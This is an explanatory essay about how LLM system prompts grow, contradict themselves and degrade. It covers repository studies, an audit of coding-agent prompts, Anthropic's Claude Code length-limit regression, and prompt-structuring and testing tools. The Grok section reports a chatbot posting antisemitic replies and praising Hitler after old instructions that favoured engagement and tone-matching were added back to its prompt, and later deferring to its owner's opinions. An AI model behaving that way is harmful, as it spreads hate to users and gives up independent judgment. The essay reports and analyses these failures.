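Anthropic's result is good evidence that many old instructions are no longer needed, at least for writing code with the newest models. It is weaker evidence that removing them changed nothing, because it covers only what Anthropic's evaluations measure. Tests of whether code works, for example, may not detect a change in how the model comments it.

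A shorter prompt also leaves more to the model's defaults, which changed most when Yang and colleagues compared versions. The travel company could leave out a rule about visas because its current model always mentions them. But it would still have to test each new model with a question about a trip abroad, and somebody would have to remember the reason for the test.

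## Prompts written by several teams, and what went wrong in deployed products

Knowing why a rule exists is harder when several people maintain the prompt, because the person who wants to change a line often didn't write it. Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 programmers from universities, start-ups and large technology companies, all of whom had built software around prompts. They had a median of 8.5 years of programming experience and had written a median of ten such prompts.

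One engineer with 20 years' experience said that two changes which worked well separately "could merge and become a terrible experience for unexplainable reasons". Standard merge tools don't detect this because they compare lines of text. They report a conflict when two people edit the same line, but not when one edits the tone guide and the other edits the refund policy. The engineer changed how she divided work with her colleagues, and also felt a "rush" to merge her own change first and avoid the extra work of making the two fit together.

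Her product used several prompts in sequence, and three other interviewees also said that prompts broke when they combined them. Running modules in separate calls keeps their text separate, but the calls still depend on one another's output, so a team has to test them together.

Interviewees had similar trouble within a single prompt. Eight of the 20 described a prompt suddenly getting worse during development, often after somebody added new requirements and the model stopped following old ones. Finding the cause was hard because a programmer can't pause a model halfway through a prompt to see what effect each line is having. Six interviewees made more or less random changes until something worked.

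That way of working produces lines that only their author can explain. One interviewee wanted simple summaries of code, so the prompt told the model to write for a sixth grader who didn't understand programming. The summaries came out too long, so the interviewee added to the prompt that "sixth graders don't really like reading", and the summaries got shorter. A colleague reading the prompt later would have trouble recognising that sentence as a length limit.

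Colleagues may also disagree about what works. Nine interviewees put worked examples in their prompts to get better results, while three thought examples made the model copy them too closely. Both can be right for different models and tasks, but colleagues who disagree about this could keep undoing each other's changes to a shared prompt.

These are recollections from a small group, partly recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and they concern models from 2024 or earlier. They show that the problem occurs in practice but not how often.

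### How prompts grow

Code repositories provide more systematic evidence because they store every earlier version of a file. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes up to August 2024 in 243 open-source Python projects, each with at least ten contributors. The researchers labelled the changes by hand. Additions made up 30.1% and removals 8.8%, and the rest were mostly modifications, rewordings and formatting.

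Developers treated rules differently from background information. The table covers changes that added, modified or removed a particular part of a prompt, and leaves out two parts that developers rarely changed.

| Part of the prompt | Share of these changes | Additions | Modifications | Removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and constraints | 60% | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Background information | 16% | 36% | 28% | 36% |
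| Output format and style | 12% | 26% | 71% | 3% |
| Examples | 8% | 44% | 47% | 9% |

Developers removed background information as often as they added it, but they added nearly four rules for each one they removed. The labels are somewhat rough, since two people who labelled the same sample agreed on only about 65% of them, but this disagreement probably can't explain such a large gap. Some of the growth is also to be expected, because the products were young and gaining features.

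Developers did not explain most of these changes. Programmers attach a short message to each set of changes they save, but only 204 of 931 such messages mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were generic, like "Tweak prompts". Only the other 62, about 7% of all the messages, gave any detail about what had changed or why.

Some edits introduced contradictions. One project's prompt asked for code in chunks of 400 lines and ended with a request to generate the next 400. A later edit changed the first number to 150 but not the second. In another project, an author asked for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" and later in the same prompt added "Keep it short!". A third prompt told the model to watch some movies instead of buying them, but kept the label "[BUY]" for the action.

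Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 such inconsistencies, about 1% of the changes. A language model had first flagged 205 candidates, so more than nine in ten were false alarms. The true number could be higher than 15, because nobody checked the changes the model didn't flag. The count also excludes contradictions that were in a prompt before the edit.

The researchers then tried to test whether edits had the effect the developers wanted. Of 101 projects that had documented a prompt change, they found usable test cases or example inputs in only seven. The output changed as intended in four of the seven. In two it stayed the same, although in one of these the developers had added worked examples. In the last, the model began to include material that nobody had asked for. Seven projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and it matters more that an outsider could not check the change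 in the other 94.

### Why a line is easier to add than to remove

A developer who adds a line to a prompt usually has a failing example to test it on. Suppose a traveller complains that the assistant recommended a hotel in a region under an official travel warning. The safety team adds the travel-warning rule, repeats the traveller's question, and sees the warning. The test takes a minute, and the team knows what result to look for.

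Now suppose that two years later somebody wants to delete the rule because a newer model seems to mention travel warnings anyway. There is no failing example to try. The developer has to show that nothing gets worse, and the questions that would reveal a problem may be rare. If the assistant would go wrong without the rule in a share *q* of conversations, the chance that a test of *n* ordinary conversations misses the problem is

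(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 1%, there is a 37% chance that the problem won't appear in a hundred test conversations. The developer would need about 300 conversations to reduce that chance to 5%, and about 3,000 if the problem arose in one conversation in a thousand. Someone would also have to notice that the warning was missing from each failed answer.

A developer who knows the reason for the rule can avoid most of this work by writing twenty questions about destinations under a warning, almost all of which will test the rule. But few of the messages in Tafreshipour and colleagues' sample explained the change. Without a record of the original complaint, a developer must either run a very large test or leave the line in place.

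Duplicate rules make removal harder still. If a prompt contains the same rule twice, deleting either copy may not change the model's output, so each copy looks unnecessary. A developer who deletes both for that reason loses the rule.

Incentives probably also favor adding lines over deleting them. Someone who deletes a line that turns out to matter causes a visible failure, while the harm from an unnecessary line is hard to trace back to it. The quick test of an added line checks only whether it fixes the complaint that prompted it. Testing how the line affects everyone else's rules would take as wide a search as testing a removal.

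### An audit of three coding agents' prompts

In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) looked for the effects of this kind of growth in the February 2026 system prompts of three coding agents. The prompts were 1,490 lines long for Claude Code, 298 for Codex CLI and 245 for Google's Gemini CLI.

Mason divided the Claude Code prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by topic and by whether it required, forbade, advised or informed. Mason then compared blocks on the same topic and found 21 cases of "interference." These are flaws in the text, which may or may not change what the model does.

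Four of the 21 were direct contradictions, all concerning TodoWrite, the agent's tool for listing its tasks. A general section told the agent to "ALWAYS use" it, but the instructions for saving code changes and for submitting them to a project said to "NEVER use" it. Mason classes these contradictions as critical because an agent saving its work has to break one of the rules. A human reader would probably see a general rule with exceptions, and the model may well do the same. But the prompt doesn't label the exceptions, so the outcome depends on how the model interprets the instructions.

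In thirteen more cases, a rule appeared in two or three places with slightly different wording. The requirement to read a file before editing it, for example, appeared in a general section and in the descriptions of two tools. The copies agreed at the time, but if somebody edits one and misses the others, the prompt will contain a contradiction, like the one that specified both 150 and 400 lines. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of how to evaluate and run such agents, reports an example from its author's own systems, in which the introductory file of a skill library contained three different counts.

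The remaining four cases were vaguer. In one, a planning mode restricts the agent's file-editing tools, while another rule forbids it to handle files through the command line. Together, these rules leave the agent no way to edit files, which the designers of the planning mode may have intended.

Gemini CLI's prompt is the closest of the three to a modular design. Its developers wrote each section as a separate function, and the software assembles the sections when the agent starts. Two of the agent's features each looked sound to Mason but didn't work together. One lets users save lasting preferences. The other shortens a long conversation by having the model summarise it under fixed headings, and the summary becomes the agent's only record of what came before. No heading covers saved preferences, so Mason concludes that the agent is certain to lose them when it shortens the conversation.

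Mason predicted this from the text without running the agent. Saved preferences could survive if the software also loads them from somewhere else. The bug report from Google that Mason treats as independent confirmation concerned an endless loop in the shortening step. The fix stopped the loop and added no heading for preferences. The report confirms that the step had problems, but not that any user lost a preference.

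Another pair of Gemini CLI rules is easier to judge from the text. One requires a sentence of explanation before every tool call. The other limits output to fewer than three lines and forbids routine narration of tool use. An agent can't easily follow both on a task that needs five tools.

Mason attributes the contradictions in Claude Code's prompt to Conway's law, Melvin Conway's 1968 argument that a system's structure comes to mirror the structure of the organisation that designed it. The contradictions would then occur where one team's section meets another's. This explanation is plausible and fits what Liang and colleagues heard. But Mason infers the separate teams from the text, without information about who wrote which section, and one author working over many months could produce the same contradictions.

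#### What the model-generated findings are worth

For a second, looser search, Mason gave each prompt to a series of language models and asked them to note whatever they found interesting. This produced 152 findings at a total cost of 27 cents. The models also rated how serious each finding was, putting only 14 in the most serious category and 93 in the two mildest.

In October 2026 Mason corrected several statements about this search. The first version of the paper said that people had reviewed all the findings and that different models had confirmed one another's. But Mason had recorded no human verdict on any of the 152 findings, so nobody can say what share are real. The models couldn't have confirmed one another's findings because Mason had told each one not to repeat what the earlier ones had found.

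The search also can't show that one way of organising a prompt is better than another. Mason associates long single documents with contradictions between sections, and modular prompts with gaps between modules, but the search covered only one prompt of each kind. Ten models searched Claude Code's prompt, while two searched Codex CLI's and three searched Gemini CLI's. Counting only the first two models on each, Claude Code's prompt, the longest, had the fewest findings per hundred lines, at 2.0, compared with 5.0 for Codex CLI and 6.9 for Gemini CLI. But models may report a similar number of findings however long the text is, so all these counts are weak evidence of quality.

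The contradictions are better evidence than the counts, because anyone can read both rules and judge whether they conflict. They come from a prompt that Anthropic has since replaced. By version 2.1.71, captured in March 2026, the tool descriptions had moved out of the main text, and the prompt had 12 headed sections where the earlier one had none. A new section on memory made up a quarter of the prompt.

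### Whether instruction files help coding agents

A flaw in the text matters only if it changes what the agent does. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran agents to test whether project instruction files help at all. They collected 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent tried each task with no file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved if the resulting code passed a set of tests.

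| Agent and model | Solved, no file | Solved, model's file | Solved, developers' file | Cost per task, no file | Cost per task, developers' file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15 | $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38 | $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13 | $0.15 |

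The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21), and raised the cost by an average of about 19%. Files written by a model lowered success by about 2 points, which could also be chance, and raised the cost by 23%. On 300 further tasks from well-known projects, they lowered success by half a point. Mason cites the experiment as evidence that model-written files reduce success, but the current version doesn't support that.

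The result doesn't show that the files are useless either. A *p*-value of 0.21 on a difference of 2.4 points corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +6 points, and many teams would pay 19% more for six extra points. The developers' files also did significantly better than the model-written ones, by about 4 points.

The agents readily followed the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the project when a file was present, which accounts for much of the cost. GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the extra instructions make the task harder.

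Much of the files' content was available elsewhere. Eight of the 12 had an overview of the project, but agents with a file didn't reach the relevant code any sooner. When the experimenters deleted all other documentation from the projects, model-written files raised success by 2.7 points on average.

The experimenters also used GPT-5.2 to test the effect of removing a category of instructions from the model-written files. Removing the instructions about testing lowered the cost per task from 47 cents to 37 on the 138 tasks, and from 33 cents to 28 on the other 300. Success fell by 1.5 points on the first set and rose by 3.4 on the second, and neither change was significant. A team could reasonably delete the section based on these results, but it couldn't be sure that the deletion was harmless.

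An agent can also pass the tests without following the project's conventions, and getting agents to follow them may be the file's main purpose. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend the files for requirements that an agent couldn't learn from the project itself.

Other results are mixed. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared agents that received the whole file, a hint about where to look things up, or neither. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists that study and Gloaguen and colleagues' as null or conflicting results. Khatri also mentions an earlier experiment in which instruction files made Codex agents more efficient, but notes that it didn't control for how the file reached the agent.

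### A length limit in Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code, a widely used product, worse by adding one line to its system prompt. According to the company's unusually detailed account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it was preparing Claude Code for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote much more than its predecessor. The line was one of several remedies. It told the agent to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 words in its final answer unless the task needed more detail.

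Anthropic tested the prompt internally for several weeks and saw no drop in its evaluations, so it released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It was already investigating complaints about Claude Code that users had been making since early March. As part of that investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations on each version. One evaluation showed that the line's length limits had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

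The line was an instruction to write shorter text and didn't mention how to write code. Anthropic doesn't explain the mechanism, but says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes the model better at hard problems. The model may work out what to do next in the text between tool calls, and a 25-word limit would cut that short. The exception for tasks that need more detail applied only to the final answer.

Anthropic also says that the line caused damage "in combination with other prompt changes". It doesn't name those changes or say whether the earlier tests included them. If they mattered, whoever wrote the length limit could not have predicted the result from that line alone, like the engineer whose two good changes merged badly.

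It is not very surprising that weeks of tests found no problem, because a small drop is hard to detect. Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks without the line and 67% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about 3,800 tasks for each version. Gloaguen and colleagues had 138. Running the same tasks under both versions reduces the number needed, but detecting a loss this small still requires either many tasks or tasks that the line is likely to affect. Anthropic's first set of evaluations may also have lacked such tasks.

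The same difficulty makes the 3% figure uncertain. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error, or say whether the figure is in percentage points. A company that runs many evaluations will sometimes see a 3% drop by chance, though chance is less likely here because two models showed the same drop. Reverting the line was sensible either way, since it took almost no effort and keeping the line would have left a suspected fault in place.

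#### Two other faults in the same report

The length limit can't have caused most of the complaints, because they began more than a month before it was introduced and it was live for only four days. Anthropic traced those to two other changes, neither of which involved the prompt's wording.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users found the product less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. On 26 March the company made a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later step, so the agent kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.

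The second fault was an ordinary programming error. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and took more than a week to find, so conventional software can also fail without an error message. But once Anthropic had found the bug, the difference between what the code should do and what it did was clear. The length limit was a well-formed instruction with no mistake of that kind, and the only sign of trouble was a lower score.

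The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own use of the product didn't reproduce the problems.

#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable will get a longer trial and a gradual release. More employees will use the public version, and new tools are meant to make prompt changes easier to review.

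Anthropic also wants text written for one model to reach only that model. It added the length limits because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but they also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The company put the rule about model-specific text in its CLAUDE.md, the instruction file that Claude Code reads, so part of the fix was itself a prompt instruction.

These controls address what went wrong, but running broad evaluations on several models for every edited line is expensive. Few of the projects that Tafreshipour and colleagues studied had even one usable test.

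### Old instructions that returned in Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users' posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to other software that feeds into Grok had unexpectedly added outdated instructions to its prompt. The update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and did not change the language model itself. The instructions stayed in the prompt for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off.

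xAI looked for the cause by removing instructions and observing the effect, as Anthropic later did with Claude Code. The update had added eleven instructions, and xAI blamed three of them. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces those three. One told Grok to be frank and unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and to reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

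Two of these could come from any company's tone guide. The travel company's brand team might ask its assistant to match the traveller's tone, which would do no harm with most travellers. On X, the same rule could have Grok match the tone of an extremist post. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to be engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Whether such a rule is safe depends on user text that its author can't see when writing it.

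Unlike in the Claude Code failure, nobody at xAI decided to add these lines to Grok's prompt. They were old instructions that the company had stopped using. Deleting a rule from the current prompt evidently doesn't remove it from every place where software could pick it up again. xAI says it tests changes to Grok before release, but it couldn't test this one because it didn't know it was making it. Afterwards, the company deleted the instructions, retested Grok on the posts that had triggered the failure, and added monitoring.

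Outsiders can't fully check this account. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, but Willison found that the line about political correctness doesn't appear in their published history. xAI had also deliberately changed the prompt at almost the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that new instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. xAI's explanation covers only the outdated lines. The company doesn't say whether it also tested removing the new ones when it looked for the cause, so the old and new lines may have had a combined effect, as Anthropic says its prompt changes did.

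A few days later, xAI had to fix two more problems, this time in its newer model, Grok 4. Willison reports that users who asked for its surname sometimes got "MechaHitler", because the model searched the web and found jokes about the earlier incident. When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI responded by adding instructions to the prompt, including one that requires the model to base its answers on independent analysis. According to The Decoder (2025), a developer noted in the updated prompt that a fix to the model itself is on the way. Once that fix arrives, somebody at xAI will have to work out whether the added instruction can be removed.

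## What structure, rewriting and testing can repair

The quickest repair is to add a line to the prompt, as xAI did with Grok 4, but somebody then has to maintain that line. More systematically, teams can reorganise the files they write the prompt in, withhold some of the text from the model, reword the whole prompt, or test it before release. Each of these remedies addresses a different failure and may do nothing for the others.

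### Tidier source text

POML, a markup language from Microsoft Research, lets a developer write a prompt much like a web page, with tags that mark the role, the task, the examples and any documents. Another tag pulls in a shared file, and a separate stylesheet controls the formatting. Software converts the markup into the ordinary text that the model receives. As the developer types, the editor marks errors such as a missing attribute and shows a preview of the finished prompt. The travel company could keep its refund-terms rule in one file and include it in every product, so there would be only one copy to update.

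Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language*, write that changing a component independently "minimizes the risk of unintended side effects elsewhere in the prompt". They don't test this, and the design gives little reason to expect it. The model still receives all the components, such as a tone guide and a refund policy, in one sequence of tokens, so changing one could affect how the model follows another.

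They measured the effect of formatting by applying different style rules to one 30-line prompt for answering questions about tables. The rules gave 73,926 possible formats, and they ran 100 of these on 283 questions with eight inexpensive models from early 2025 or before. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 6% and 62% depending on the format, and Gemini 2.0 Flash between 72% and 83%. The best format differed from model to model.

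A stylesheet makes such experiments easy to run, but the format that scores best out of a hundred does so partly by luck. Zhang and colleagues split the questions at random many times and compared how the formats ranked on each part. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.93 for Phi-3 Medium, a small model with huge differences between formats, but only 0.31 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A team that picked Gemini's best format would probably find that it scores lower on new questions.

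Seven people who had never used POML also tried it for about 90 minutes each. They liked the preview and the tags for loading documents, and five could imagine using it in their work. Of the four who had to adapt a prompt to a much smaller model, two only partly succeeded. POML makes a prompt easier to reformat for another model, but the developer still has to find out what works for that model.

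*When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents CNL-P, a restricted language for writing prompts. A CNL-P prompt has separate blocks for the persona, constraints, data types, variables and commands, each with a fixed grammar. Since every variable has a declared type, a checking program can find some errors before any model runs the prompt. In one test case, the prompt passed the region "JP" to a function that accepted only US, CA, AU, UK and IN. The program caught this error, while GPT-4o repeatedly missed it. Over 47 cases with planted errors, the program scored 100% and GPT-4o 76.6%.

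The planted errors came from 14 types that match the grammar, so the test mainly shows that the program finds what its designers built it to find. The program would report no errors in the first-name and personal-data rules, because the grammar allows free text inside a constraint and both rules are valid.

The evidence that CNL-P makes prompts more modular consists of opinions about how they read. GPT-4o rated 93 converted prompts out of 100, and six people rated 30 of them as low, medium or high. Both GPT-4o and the people rated CNL-P as more modular than two simpler templates. Nobody edited one block and checked whether the model's other behaviour stayed the same. The raters with programming experience said their modularity scores generally depended on the format, not on what a particular prompt contained. When Xing and colleagues ran five models on six classification tasks, CNL-P was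 about as accurate as plain language, so the extra structure apparently does no harm but didn't improve the answers.

Prompt decorators are shorter commands, such as "+++Tone(style=formal)", that a user puts above a request. Another command keeps them active for the whole conversation. Kalami Heris (2025), in *Prompt Decorators*, defines twenty of them and illustrates them with worked examples, but doesn't test them on a benchmark. Kalami Heris acknowledges that commands for refinement, tone and format can interfere with one another, and that different models interpret the same command differently, so a compact name makes an instruction easier to reuse but doesn't determine how a model will respond to it.

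#### Compiling a prompt before release

In *Building scalable AI agents with modular prompt transpilation*, Mahesh (2026), an engineer at Google, describes a build process for prompts. Teams write prompt fragments in separate files. A main template lists the fragments to include and has placeholders for values such as the environment name. Before release, software assembles the prompt into a single file. The build fails if a fragment is missing, a placeholder has no value, or fragments include each other in a circle. Another check rebuilds the prompt from its sources and compares it with the stored copy.

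Mahesh reports no measurements, but some of the benefits are clear without them. The four travel teams would have the complete prompt in one file, which someone could read before release. A comparison with a stored copy might also have exposed the outdated instructions in Grok's prompt, if it used the text that actually reached the model.

Compilation can also remove a contradiction. In Mahesh's example, a setting determines whether an agent may recommend repairs, and the build includes either the rule that permits this or the rule that forbids it. The travel company could add a similar setting for names, so that each product received either the first-name rule or the personal-data rule. Somebody would first have to notice the contradiction and decide which products need which rule. The build can't fix interference between two compatible rules, because both must be in the finished file.

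### Leaving text out of the prompt

A module can't affect a prompt that doesn't contain it. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, editing the second of two learned blocks did not change accuracy in any of the 2,416 comparisons on prompts that contained only the first. No other form of isolation guarantees this, which is the main argument for loading skills only when a task needs them. Mahesh recommends a permanent base prompt with the agent's identity and safety rules, and separate skills that the agent fetches for particular jobs.

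The model may fail to fetch the right skill, however. Suppose it loads a needed skill with probability *r* and then follows an instruction in it with probability *p*(short), while it would follow the same instruction with probability *p*(long) in a prompt that contained everything. Loading on demand is better if

*r* × *p*(short) > *p*(long)

In tests by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o followed 94% of instructions given alone and 85% of those given in groups of ten. At those rates, moving an instruction from a group of ten into its own skill would improve compliance only if the model loaded the right skill more than 90% of the time (0.85 / 0.94). Yan and colleagues found that this is far from certain when a library contains similar skills, and no error appears when the model loads nothing. A travel warning is therefore a poor candidate for an optional skill, even though it applies to few conversations.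 The warm-tone rule and the length limit apply to every answer, so loading them on demand would save nothing.

#### Several calls instead of one

Separate calls to the model also keep modules apart, as Lin and Liu note. The travel assistant's first call could collect three flights with prices and refund terms, and a second could rewrite the result in the brand team's tone. The request for a warm tone would then not affect which fare conditions the first call selected.

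Splitting the prompt moves the risk to the point where one call passes its output to the next. The second call might shorten "non-refundable after 3 May" to "book soon!", because its prompt doesn't include the rule that the refund terms are compulsory. If the company adds that rule to the second call, the tone guide and the legal rule are in one prompt again. Failures also accumulate along the chain. If three calls each succeed 97% of the time, independently, all three succeed in about 91% of conversations. Every extra call adds cost and delays the answer.

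#### Rules that a program can enforce

Some rules don't need a language model. A program can count words, check that JSON is valid, or restrict generation to valid JSON. The travel company could also print the refund terms under each price directly from the fare record, instead of asking the model to write them. The prompt would no longer need the refund rule, so rewording other parts of the prompt couldn't weaken it.

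Stoica and colleagues list failures that such checks might have prevented. An Air Canada chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. A Chevrolet chatbot agreed to sell a late-model car for $1. For the car, they suggest writing down what counts as a valid offer, such as a minimum price, and monitoring the chatbot's offers. This works if a program can find the offer in the text, which is much easier when the model has to enter prices in a labelled field. A valid JSON reply can still contain the wrong refund policy because, as they also note, output formats mostly describe syntax.

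If a program enforces a 100-word limit and finds 104 words in an answer, it can cut the text or ask for another answer. Cutting the text at 100 words could remove the last flight's refund terms. Asking again takes time, and in Vasileva's tests repeated attempts helped less than half as much as independent attempts would have. Enforcing the length limit in code therefore doesn't resolve its conflict with the prompt's instruction to include refund terms.

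Code makes conflicts visible. If one check requires the traveller's first name in every answer and another forbids it, every answer fails one of them. The brand and safety teams would discover the contradiction in the first test, whereas a contradiction between two sentences in a prompt could go unnoticed for years.

### Rewriting the whole prompt

When many rules have to stay in one prompt, a developer can try to word them better. Anand and Chattaraj tested an "instruction compiler", a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 that rewrites a list of instructions. It groups them by type, with reasoning first and format last, merges those that overlap, and adds a note of the form "X conflicts with Y, prioritize X" where two conflict. It is not allowed to add or remove any instruction. The result is a numbered checklist that ends with a reminder to verify every item. A developer runs the compiler once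 and uses the new prompt for every question.

The study compared the rewritten prompts with the originals on stacks of 8 to 20 instructions. Two control versions tested whether length or order alone could explain any difference. One padded the original, and the other sorted its instructions by type without rewriting them.

| Model | Change in follow rate, 8 to 20 instructions (95% interval) | Original, 20 instructions | Rewritten | Padded | Sorted |
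| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | +11.0 points (7.9 to 14.5) | 20% | 32% | 21% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.3 points (1.2 to 5.5) | 45% | 50% | 48% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.2 points (−4.7 to 2.2) | 63% | 56% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5-mini gained almost nothing from the two controls, padding and sorting, so the new wording must account for most of its improvement. Anand and Chattaraj stress that the rewritten prompt beat both controls on every model. But on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the controls made results considerably worse, and with twenty instructions the original prompt did best.

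The experiment doesn't test the parts of the rewrite separately, so the gain could come from the merging, the notes about conflicts, the checklist or the final reminder, which a developer could add without a compiler. Anand and Chattaraj also didn't compare the result with a prompt that a competent person had edited by hand.

They then tried nine models from three companies with twenty instructions each. Smaller models' follow rates rose 6 to 9 points, while Claude Opus and Gemini Pro lost 1 to 2 and GPT-5.5 gained 4. The correlation between a model's original follow rate and its gain was −0.85. This is partly an artifact of subtracting the original rate to calculate the gain, since an original rate that is low by chance inflates the result. Weak models also have more room to improve, but GPT-5-mini closed only about a fifth of its gap to the usual 80% ceiling for twenty instructions.

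The compiler's instructions don't specify how to choose between conflicting rules, so in a company with several teams, a language model would decide whether the brand team's rule or the safety team's prevails. The notes about conflicts would at least put the decision in writing, and a person could review it before release. Anand and Chattaraj propose a later version that would use checking programs to find pairs of rules that can't both be followed, drop the less important rule and notify the developer with what would amount to an error message, but they haven't built it.

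Merging also makes it unclear which team owns which part of the prompt. If the compiler combines the legal team's sentence with one from the product team, neither team can edit its own rule in the finished prompt. They have to change the source and recompile, which may also reword every other team's rules.

#### Optimisers that check each requirement

An automatic optimiser proposes new versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the best score. Yang and colleagues suspected that a single overall score gives it too little to work with. They took prompts with 19 stated requirements for Llama 3.3 70B and compared four methods:

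- OpenAI's optimiser rewrites a prompt without running it.
- COPRO tries several versions and uses a judge model's score from 1 to 10.
- COPRO-R, their variant, receives the average result of separate checks on every requirement.
- Their Bayesian method leaves the wording alone and searches for the best subset of requirements to state.

The last three methods could each try nine prompts on 30 examples. Nineteen requirements have 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible subsets, so the Bayesian method uses earlier results to select which subset to try next.

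| Prompt | Requirements met, code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Tokens, travel advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | 299 |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 1,233 |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% | 234 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 281 |
| Bayesian | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 170 |

COPRO-R improved scores by 5.8 points on average and the Bayesian method by 3.8, and the mean of the two is the paper's headline figure of 4.8. Yang and colleagues report that the Bayesian method cut tokens by 41 to 45%, though the average lengths they give work out to a cut of 43 to 51%. The gains were uneven, and on travel advice both methods improved the result by less than a point, well within the variation between prompts. The invented travel company would therefore mainly get a shorter prompt.

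COPRO-R also had feedback from the same kind of check that graded the final answers, an advantage that ordinary optimisers lacked. This supports writing a check for each requirement, but the optimiser may have learned to satisfy the checks' quirks.

The Bayesian method dropped 77% of format requirements, compared with 53% of all requirements, probably because models often meet format requirements unprompted. Dropped requirements still matter to the product, so Yang and colleagues recommend testing all requirements in the background, even those left out of the prompt.

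### Testing what the model does

Many prompt tests check only the text. Of the four open-source agent systems that Lin and Liu examined, OpenHands tests whether its 51 templates render, aider tests its parser, career-ops checks the structure of its files, and OpenClaw relies on manual checks. All four could pass their automatic tests even if the model did not follow half of its instructions.

Lin and Liu propose four tests of behaviour. A team would compare each module's results alone and in the full prompt, retest the existing modules whenever it adds one, test the prompt after harmless changes to its layout, and repeat everything for a new model. Each test needs a way to tell whether an answer is right, which Stoica and colleagues call a *solution specification* and distinguish from a statement of the task. For example, "State the refund terms" describes the task, while a list of 200 fares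 with the terms that each correct answer must contain would let somebody check the answers.

Dividing a prompt into modules helps here because each requirement can be checked separately. Egami and Hamasaki (2026), in *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content*, used GPT-5-mini to split 1,150 prompts into POML files for the role, background, requirements, examples and output format. They checked answers from three larger models against the requirements and trained a small model on the best answer to each prompt. The small model followed 47.3% of requirements, compared with 45.5% after training on randomly chosen answers. Joint success rose from 15.8% to 16.1%, which is consistent with an increase from 57 to 58 successes out of 361 prompts.

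A fix also needs testing on more than the failure that prompted it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examines the logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own code after studying a failed task. A typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. In a separate experiment, small models revised their own instructions. When the instructions contained no planted mistakes, revisions that targeted one failure lowered the overall score, mostly because they rewrote the line that controlled the length and format of answers.

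Retesting only the edited module can miss failures that appear when it is combined with others. *When Skills Fail to Compose* tested updates to a learned block that were meant to preserve what the block did alone. When one particular operation followed the block, accuracy still fell by a median of 9 to 32 points, depending on the model. English instructions are more robust than learned blocks, but the team that edits the refund policy should also rerun the tone guide's tests.

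#### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the assistant states the refund terms correctly in 90% of answers, and an edit elsewhere lowers this to 87%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the number of answers needed from each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

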